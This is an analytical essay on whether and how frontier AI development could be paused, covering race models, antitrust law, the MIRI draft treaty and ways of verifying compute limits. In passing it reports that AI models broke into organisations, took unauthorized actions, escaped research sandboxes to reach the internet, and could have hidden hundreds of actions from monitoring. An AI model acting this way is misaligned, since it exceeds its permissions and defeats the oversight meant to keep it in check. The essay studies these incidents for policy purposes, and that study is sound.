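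The more companies there are, the harder it is for each to be confident that all the others will pause. Suppose there are five, and a pause is worth joining only if all of them join. Even if each of the other four is 80% likely to pause, and they decide independently, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. That is below the 50% threshold, so the fifth company races.

Nobody knows the real payoffs, but they depend partly on how much a company gains by arriving first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* compares AI development to a winner-take-all contest, and if recursive self-improvement let the leader pull away permanently, the payoff for racing alone would be enormous. It is much smaller if rivals can match each advance within months, as they mostly have so far. Racing alone is also worth less to a company if doing so might destroy the company too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of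 Frontier AI* (2026) separates three reasons to race: impatience for the rewards, the fact that much of the danger falls on others, and the prize for beating a rival.

The game above is played once, but real companies face this choice every few months, so the speed of detection also matters. If rivals can spot a company that has gone back to racing and respond within weeks, it won't be racing alone for long, and its payoff of 5 may shrink back towards 3.

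### More rivals and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of an AI race that economists still cite. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

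A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity" and ranges from 0, when teams don't mind who wins, to 1, when losing is as bad to them as a disaster.

When nobody knows how capable any team is, even their own, every one of the *n* teams chooses the same level of safety:

s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

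Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they have more rivals and when they hate losing. They take more precautions when µ is high, because winning then depends mainly on skill and skipping precautions gains them little. The table uses the paper's formulas with µ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows anyone's capability | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
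| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Armstrong and his co-authors found that, surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's progress, because a leader who learns that the runner-up is close behind cuts back on safety to stay in front. They suggest building trust between teams, having them agree on common aims, or merging the teams.

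The model explains the pressure on companies well, but it leaves out most of what a pause would involve. Each team chooses only once, so it can't respond to a rival that cuts corners, and no team can choose to wait. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, whereas real customers will sometimes pay for a more reliable product.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that react to each other. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete halt to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if that risk is low and pace themselves, purely out of self-interest, if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, much as in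 the assurance game.

How high is high? In their model, pacing together is worth at least as much to the firms as racing together when

λ ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

Here λ is the rate of disaster from racing, *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and α − β is how fast profits grow when both firms race. Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year in a race and safety research moves half as fast as the firms can. Slowing to the pace of safety research then cuts profit growth to 5% a year, so the firms prefer it only if the risk of disaster from racing is about 5% a year or more.

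Those inputs are invented, but the result is worrying. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is a little over 1% a year, and at that level of risk two firms that cared only about profit would still prefer to race. Real executives would presumably also want to stay alive, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that care about wider losses find it easier to pace themselves.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict Armstrong and his co-authors, who found that ignorance was safer. The results differ because teams in Armstrong's model can't use what they learn to respond to a rival's move, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's can slow down or speed up. Companies do change their plans during a race, so the newer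 model is probably the better guide on this point. But it includes only two firms and assumes that safety research advances at the same rate however much they spend on it.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race based their choices partly on their opponent's previous move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. If companies behave similarly, the leader can slow down more easily than its rivals can, and the companies in second or third place are the least likely to follow.

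### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) believes that a careful company can change how its rivals behave without leaving the race. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can adopt, and its reputation for responsibility attracts good researchers. When candidates join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

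In terms of the game, he is trying to raise the reward for caution, so that even a company that doesn't share his fears benefits from it. There is some evidence that he can. OpenAI promised to take in embedded evaluators after Anthropic did. When Anthropic refused demands from the Pentagon earlier in 2026, its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing Axios.

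Restraint is harder to spread than good practices, which a company can adopt while it keeps racing. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude, its AI model, for roughly six months because it was unsure whether such a new technology was safe. OpenAI launched ChatGPT before Claude reached the market, so Anthropic lost the chance to be first and the industry hardly slowed down.

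The main objection is that a company trying to lead by example also speeds everyone up. Amodei concedes much of this, writing that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws its rivals into both races. That is a bad trade-off if even the best company's precautions are inadequate, as he thinks they are. He also points to Amodei's admission that the strategy still works, though less effectively, for a company that isn't in the lead.

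Anthropic has not been slowing down. METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If it left the frontier, progress might not slow much, provided others are only months behind, and those others might be less careful. But if they are that close, Anthropic could also fall back a little and still influence them. The race to the top is a good argument for having a careful company near the frontier, but a weaker one for having that company push the frontier forward.

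### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Until February 2026, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks, required it to pause or delay training more advanced models if their abilities outran its safety controls, Firstpost reported. The third version, which took effect on 24 February, removed that requirement, and Anthropic would no longer hold back on those grounds unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

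The company's reasons were that its rivals were pressing ahead and that governments had not passed laws to restrain everyone. In the two-company game, the old pledge committed Anthropic to pausing even when its rival raced, for the worst payoff of 1. If the rival will race regardless, pausing achieves little and leaves the less careful company in front. A PC Gamer article said the change probably wasn't a huge surprise but called it "unnerving all the same".

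The case for the old pledge is stronger than that reasoning suggests. In an assurance game, a company's promise to pause makes its rivals more willing to pause, so withdrawing the promise makes them less willing. The new condition also means that if two companies each believe they have no significant lead, neither will pause, however dangerous their models are.

Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, blamed AI companies for the pressure that Anthropic described. According to Atlas Daily, he told Axios that the companies had stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to make their voluntary promises law. This is fairer as a criticism of the industry as a whole than of Anthropic, since Amodei publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI. Still, Anthropic already faced competition when it published the pledge,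 and the pledge needed to hold under that competition.

### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back work several times in the months after Anthropic dropped its pledge. If the companies were all in a simple prisoner's dilemma, none would slow down alone. The table includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

| Company and time | Trigger | What it held back | Length |
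|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face break-in | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run of that kind | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second |
| Anthropic, summer | Its models broke into three organisations during tests | Outside cybersecurity tests, and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the riskier training |
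| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, late September | Its researchers' safety concerns | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; the company wanted a higher standard | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, cautiously praised the company's August pause. She argued that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not delaying for a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported her view but said there was no assurance that either OpenAI or Anthropic would take enough time under market pressure.

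Anthropic had also been slowing some of its work, but it disclosed this only on 31 August, when most of the reinforcement learning had already resumed, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. The pause also held back product work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work while product teams stopped developing new features. But rivals couldn't respond to the pause while they didn't know about it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than one-off decisions.

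OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after pausing both, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, which OpenAI says it fixed.

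The public did not learn until 23 October that training had resumed, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

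OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, said that the September pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. It also said that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals keep to comparable standards, which is the assurance problem. No competitor seems to have halted its own training in response.

OpenAI showed a different kind of restraint when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. It presumably lost sales, though it has not said how much. Keeping a model off the market protects the public from its misuse, but doesn't by itself prevent a company from using the model in its own research or training a better one. Six weeks after OpenAI's decision,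 Anthropic announced the new models Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

Anthropic's November delay is the most interesting of these cases because the company says no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted it. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January while continuing smaller research projects, and Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by then. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, are moving to safety projects, and that the company has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

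Amodei called six weeks "substantial", since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may explain the rise, but it doesn't support the idea that every delay hurts a company's share price.

OpenAI's leaders published their own essay later the same day. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, echoed Amodei's concerns and proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Neither proposal commits OpenAI to a delay like Anthropic's.

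Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Work on security, alignment and safety is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. The wait is meant to give people time to examine each model before it helps build the next.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the law should require the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days. Acting alone, Anthropic is starting with 14 days, less than a quarter of that. The difference is a rough measure of how much competition affects a company's plans.

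These cases show that a company can slow down on its own, but most of them are weak evidence that companies will make sacrifices for the sake of others. A company whose agents can escape from its own systems has selfish reasons to stop and fix the problem, such as avoiding lawsuits, stolen secrets and angry customers. A short pause may be its best option even if its rivals keep racing. Self-interest explains the November delay less well, although better protection against theft benefits Anthropic too.

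A company that pauses alone can also delay the frontier by no more than its lead over its closest rival. If that rival is three months behind, a six-week pause could delay the most advanced AI by six weeks, but a year-long pause would delay it by only about three months, because the rival would then take the lead. Vance is therefore partly right. Worried companies can delay the frontier by stopping, and they have done so, but only by weeks or months. A longer delay would require their rivals to slow down too.

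### Why rivals can't simply agree

A chief executive who wants to slow down without losing ground could ask competitors to slow down too, but in the United States that could be the start of an illegal conspiracy. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down on its own, and several may do so at once if each decides independently. The legal trouble starts when companies promise to slow down if the others do, which is the promise they need to exchange in an assurance game.

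Good intentions are a poor defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose ethics code stopped members from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that they could not suppress competition on the ground that competition itself was unsafe. AI companies that agreed to stop racing because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

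Governments have also acted against agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. European Union law expressly bans agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. An AI pause would hold back technology that might endanger the public, while these cases concerned technology that protected it. That difference matters morally, but a company would be rash to rely on it in court.

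These laws exist for a good reason. Companies that agreed to stop improving their products could spend less on research and charge more for what they already had. Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the industry, told MyJoyOnline that if AI companies stopped training models, "Their margins might improve". Customers and smaller rivals could reasonably wonder whether safety was the real motive for such an agreement.

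Some cooperation is much less risky. Companies can usually share information about dangerous behaviour or develop common tests, as long as each stays free to decide what to build and sell. They may also lobby together for a law, and US courts protect such lobbying even when the law would reduce competition. In August, Anthropic asked specifically for a "lawful" mechanism for coordinated pacing.

The simplest way around the antitrust problem is for a government to order every frontier developer to wait. The companies would need no exemption, because they would be obeying the law and wouldn't have to agree on anything. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out several schemes in which developers stop certain work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. They range from voluntary pauses under public pressure, through an agreement among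 developers, to a legal duty to pause. The agreement is the most exposed to antitrust law and the legal duty the least.

Congress could instead exempt a voluntary agreement from antitrust law, as it has done for other kinds of cooperation. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust rules. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate deliveries with protection against antitrust claims. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but a favourable answer doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing for three times their losses.

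An antitrust exemption for AI could cover only training above a stated level, exclude any discussion of prices, customers or pay, require an official to attend the meetings, and expire after a year or two unless Congress renewed it. Those limits would make it harder for companies to use the exemption as cover for a cartel. However, an American exemption would not protect them in Europe, where they sell the same models and the law explicitly prohibits agreements to limit technical development.

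## What would a pause forbid, and could it be verified?

An antitrust exemption for training "above a stated level" would need someone to set the level and someone else to detect companies that exceeded it. Most calls for a pause leave out both. They also tend to be vague about what must stop, who must comply, how long the pause would last and what would end it. Supporters of a pause give very different answers to these questions.

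A developer trains a frontier model, uses it inside the company, sells access to it, and uses it to help build the next one. A halt to sales alone would leave the company free to do the other three. A halt to training would prevent more capable models from being built, but existing models would keep running, and they already do a good deal of AI research. Dario Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days covers only the use of a new model to build better ones. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) reports that regulators could extend this wait considerably. Above certain capability levels, he would also let them block training or deployment if safety has not been proven, without having to identify an immediate danger.

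A pause could set a limit on *compute*, the computing power used to train or run AI, which engineers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A company can calculate how many operations a training run will need before it starts, but nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do. A limit based on capability would more directly address what people fear, but a test can find a dangerous ability only once a model has it. Governments could also limit the number of chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count.

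In November 2026 OpenAI suggested another measure, *perplexity*, which reflects how badly a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing at random among eight words. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* notes that OpenAI published its own record and asked other companies to do the same. Better algorithms lower perplexity just as extra chips do, so a company couldn't use them to get around a limit on perplexity. But the measure covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its perplexity, and two companies' scores are comparable only if both models are tested on the same text and neither was trained on it.

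Proposals also differ on how a pause should end. The 2023 letter asked for at least six months, regardless of what was learned in that time. Under the coordinated pausing scheme that Jonas Schuett helped design, a failed test triggers a pause. He said in Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* that developers would resume once they could show the model was safe, which could mean many pauses of different lengths.

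Dan Hendrycks wants an indefinite halt to the biggest training runs. According to Constantin, Hendrycks would exempt narrow models, such as voice models and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and would use the pause to make them more secure and help patch critical infrastructure.

| Proposal | What stops | The line | What ends it |
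|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training | More powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months pass |
| Alaga and Schuett | Certain work at every frontier developer | A failed test for dangerous capabilities | Developers show that the model is safe |
| Amodei | Use of a new model to build better ones | A large gain in capability | 60 to 90 days pass, unless regulators extend the wait |
| Hendrycks | Training of general models | The biggest runs | No end date |

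### A treaty in fifteen articles

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Nate Soares heads, has gone much further and drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, each with a commentary. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had already borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to propose a worldwide limit, but the MIRI draft contains enough numbers for a reader to check whether it would work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as an example of such an agreement, and its drafters describe the numbers as their best guesses.

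Under Articles I and II of the draft treaty, each country promises not to build superintelligence or let anyone else build it on its territory. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test whether a model can do that, so the treaty presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

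**Article III: who decides.** The United States and China form an executive council and can add other members. The council acts only by consensus. A technical body under it runs the inspections and can tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. (Whether China would agree to any of this is a separate question.)

Article IV requires countries to ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The cap for further training of an existing model is 10²³. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must submit its code and data for review, use only approved methods, and get written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Runs below 10²² need no permission. The technical body can make exceptions for things like medical AI and self-driving cars.

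These caps would ban training runs far smaller than those behind the largest existing models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the limit, and by the middle of 2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the treaty would allow. People could keep using all of these models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the cap so low because no one knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because they expect the same amount of compute to achieve more each year.

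**Articles V to VII** cover chips. Within 120 days, every connected group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) has to be in a facility that governments have declared and inspectors can enter. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do. Officials track new chips from the factory onwards. If inspectors can't tell what a group of chips is doing, its owner has to switch it off.

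Under Articles VIII and IX, countries restrict research that would make general AI more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on ways to spread training over scattered sites. Applied work in fields such as drug discovery stays legal. To check on each other, the two governments interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

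Articles X to XII cover inspections and the use of force. A country that suspects cheating can request a *challenge inspection* of any site, and the host must allow access within 24 hours. No country has to accept more than twenty of these inspections a year. As a last resort, members may disable a dangerous project by cyberattack or military strike, even in a country that never signed.

The inspection clause in the MIRI draft is weak because it requires consensus on the executive council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the drafters took the idea, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. The other side would at least learn something from a refusal under the MIRI draft, but treating that refusal as grounds for a military strike is dangerous when the treaty is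 between nuclear powers.

**Articles XIII to XV** cover review and exit. The technical body tests models trained within the limits to see whether the limits still make sense, and the members hold a review every three years. The treaty has no end date. A country may leave with a year's notice, but first has to remove or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. The drafters suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a multi-year record of solving the problems they set themselves and governments can control misuse. They think that might take decades.

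### How quickly a cap wears out

Suppose somebody owns exactly 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep outside a declared facility, and secretly trains a model on them day and night. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and about twice as many in the coarser 8-bit kind. A well-run training job gets perhaps half of that in practice, so the 16 chips together manage

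16 × 1,978 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

and would reach the cap after

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years.

That is slow enough to deter most people. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips would do the same amount of computation in under three hours, so the drafters want the biggest sites monitored from the first day. The cap on further training of existing models looks less secure, because the 16 chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks.

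A fixed cap on training compute would allow increasingly capable models as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen to a third of its previous level each year. If that continued, a model that needs nine times the cap today could be trained within it in two years.

| Years after the cap takes effect | 10²⁴ FLOP does the work of | Time 16 chips need to match the original cap | Registration size that would give the original protection |
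|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 2 years | 16 chips |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 8 months | 5 chips |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 81 days | Fewer than 2 chips |
| 3 | 27 × 10²⁴ | 27 days | Less than 1 chip |
| 5 | 243 × 10²⁴ | 3 days | About a fifteenth of a chip |

To keep their initial level of protection, governments would have to register every H100 by the third year, and soon after that consider registering gaming computers. The draft is already a year old, and on the same trend, 10²⁴ FLOP can now do what took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the drafters chose the number.

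The threefold rate is an average from the past and could easily be too high or too low for the future. Progress also comes in jumps. One study the drafters cite found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, on its own cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. AI systems that do research might speed up progress further, while a ban on publishing new methods would presumably slow it down.

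A cap on compute can work on its own for only a year or two. After that, governments can keep lowering the limit and tracking down smaller and smaller groups of chips, try to stop the research that makes those small groups dangerous, or do both, as the MIRI draft does.

### Finding the chips

*Verification* means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. The United States and China wouldn't take each other's word, and neither would two AI companies. Verifying a pause on training first requires finding the AI chips, and the best place to start is where they are made. Nvidia designs most of these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines TSMC needs to make those processors. China has its own chip industry, but building a new one in secret would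 be extremely hard.

Chips already in use are harder to trace. Investigators would search several years of sales records for gaps, and they would find some. MIRI's researchers think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for more than 6,000 groups of 16.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power. Each H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, and satellites can see the power lines, the substations and the heat. The MIRI team believes intelligence agencies could probably find sites a tenth of that size. But 16 chips draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car, which satellites can't detect. To find clusters that small, inspectors have to rely on paperwork, informants and searches.

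This table summarises the main methods, largely following the MIRI team's assessment.

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | New chips, and most past purchases | Smuggled and resold chips | Records exist, but governments would have to demand them |
| Satellites and power use | Sites with about 10,000 chips or more | Small groups, and what any chip is computing | Intelligence agencies can do it now |
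| Inspections | Whether a site holds chips, and how many | Sites that nobody suspects | Familiar from nuclear and chemical treaties, but AI inspectors need training |
| Checks built into chips | Where a chip is and what sort of work it is doing | Older chips, and ones whose owners defeat the check | Two to five years for a dependable version |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects of any size, including research | Small, loyal teams | Needs laws against retaliation, and offers of asylum |

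The estimate of two to five years for checks built into chips comes from a 2024 study by Onni Aarne and colleagues, who thought weaker versions might be ready within months. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress, so they kept the full two to five years. Until those checks are ready, somebody has to visit the chips, which is why the draft calls for keeping them in a limited number of buildings.

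The methods are stronger together. If a secret project faced three independent checks in a year, each with a 40% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%.

That depends heavily on the checks being independent. A company hiding chips from its government has to get past the tax office, the electricity supplier and its own staff. A government hiding chips from another government may control all three, so one decision could defeat several checks at once. Satellites, foreign informants and surprise inspections matter most in that case, because the government hiding the chips doesn't control them in the same way.

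The timetable is also optimistic. Article V gives countries 120 days to gather every group of more than 16 chips, but according to an appendix to the same draft, the smaller groups, with between 16 and 100 chips, would take two years to find. A group near the top of that range could be used to finish a forbidden training run in about four months. A single run of that size, a small fraction of today's largest, probably wouldn't matter much in the first year, but it might by the third.

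### What the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they still need to know what its chips are being used for. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does, at least with the methods of 2025. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables between the machines, so that the data centre could still run finished models for customers but could not train large ones. Owners could also declare what computations their chips had run, and inspectors could rerun a sample to see whether the results matched. Cameras and power meters would help show whether anyone had tampered with the setup.

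It is much harder to judge what a finished model is being used for. In a talk on the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that verification is difficult, particularly telling benign AI from dangerous AI. A data centre helping a hospital may look identical from the outside to one helping a laboratory design a better training method. To tell them apart, an inspector or trusted software has to examine the work itself, which may include medical records and trade secrets.

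The MIRI draft mostly avoids this problem by assuming that it hasn't arrived yet. The draft says that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. That assumption looks outdated if METR is right that AI's help largely explains why Anthropic has sped up. A pause that stopped training but let companies run their best models freely could allow much of the research to continue without the big training runs that inspectors know how to spot.

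The drafters anticipated this problem and warned that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments will need to control how people run models as well as how they train them, and that the checks will be more invasive. Hendrycks's version has the same gap if companies can still use their existing models for research. Amodei's wait targets that use, but it would be one of the hardest rules to check from outside, because an engineer could break it just by asking the wrong model for help. Checking it would probably require someone inside the company.

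### Does it take a surveillance state?

At the DealBook panel, Hendrycks said that he used to prefer narrow technical rules, but that the companies had blocked them for years. Constantin quotes him as saying, "So now it's, we're going to need a more blunt intervention." Max Hodak was responding to this kind of pause when he warned about a surveillance state.

The charge seems exaggerated when applied to Hendrycks's proposal. The biggest training runs happen in very large buildings that a handful of companies own and governments mostly know about already. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and government inspectors must be present when an American slaughterhouse is operating. Few people consider either arrangement a police state. A ban on the largest runs would need similar inspections, plus sales records for a product that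 most people will never buy.

Hodak's objection is much stronger against a halt meant to last for decades. The MIRI draft already includes interviews with researchers, checks on their employment, sting operations against chip dealers and rewards for people who hand in their chips. The number of people to monitor also grows quickly. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, few enough for an intelligence agency to monitor. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know enough to train a small model. As algorithms improved, monitoring would have to cover smaller and more common computers, eventually including those in people's homes.

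Scher and his co-authors accept that last point. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, which they give as a reason to restrict research now. They argue that if the authorities monitor a few thousand specialists now, they won't have to monitor everybody else later. The argument is coherent, though the specialists are unlikely to welcome it.

They also argue that the present course is the greater threat to freedom. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they write, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. A treaty with two rival governments on its council is at least harder for one person to take over. This reply works for readers who expect superintelligence soon. Those who think it is fifty years away have good reason to refuse real intrusions now to prevent a tyranny that may never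 come. The reply also doesn't answer the concerns of citizens whose government already spies on its researchers and would welcome an international reason to do more.

A law could avoid some of the intrusion by confining inspectors to AI chips, forbidding them from passing what they learn to the police or tax authorities, and requiring a court order before anybody searched a home or office. These limits would let some small violations through, so the people designing a pause have to decide how many to accept. If a single violation could end the world, as MIRI's researchers believe, they can accept none, and there will always be pressure for more surveillance. A pause meant only to slow AI development could tolerate a few violations.

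### Ideas are hard to inspect

Research on algorithms needs far less equipment than a frontier training run. A new method may begin with a few people, who can test it on a small model before anyone has a reason to notice. The MIRI team concedes that a determined intelligence service would probably spot a large secret effort but might miss a small one.

They reply that a ban doesn't have to be perfect to slow research down. Besides a salary, most researchers want colleagues and some recognition, and a secret project offers little of either. If journals stopped publishing the work and funders stopped paying for it, fewer people would do it and they couldn't easily build on each other's results. Anyone who wanted to use a new method in a permitted run above 10²² FLOP would also have to show the code to inspectors, who would see that the method wasn't on the approved list.

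The historical record on restricting knowledge is mixed. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government. It is still unsettled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued a magazine to keep an article about the hydrogen bomb out of print, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court ruled. The United States also classed strong encryption as a weapon until 1996 to stop it from spreading, but it spread anyway. Encryption needed only a computer, whereas bomb designers also needed uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to get. AI research falls somewhere between the two.

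A research ban would therefore probably slow progress without stopping it. Halving the rate would still be valuable, since a cap that would have become ineffective in three years might then last six. But the ban would also stop the open discussion of how current models work that alignment researchers need. The draft permits research that doesn't advance general capabilities, but an experiment can easily make a model both safer and more capable. Officials in the technical body would have to decide hundreds of times a year whether research qualifies, under pressure from both sides.

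### Will a temporary ban ever end?

Opponents also suspect that a temporary pause would become permanent. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling and promised to reconsider it by 1990. It is still in force. Most people are happy about that, but a company told to stop training "until it is safe" might reasonably worry that it would never be allowed to resume. Officials also have a reason to keep a ban, because they are blamed if something goes wrong after they lift it but seldom blamed for cures that went undiscovered while it was in force.

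Other moratoriums have ended. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make flu and related viruses more dangerous, and in December 2017 it resumed the funding under new rules. That pause covered a narrow set of experiments, and officials used the time to write those rules. A pause on AI would be more likely to end if the law specified what evidence would be enough to lift it and who would judge that evidence.

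The MIRI draft does poorly here. It suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions but leaves the details open. Any change to the treaty needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep the whole world paused by refusing. The draft favors preparing for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and it notes that leaders could later settle for a shorter one, though they could do so only if they agreed with each other.

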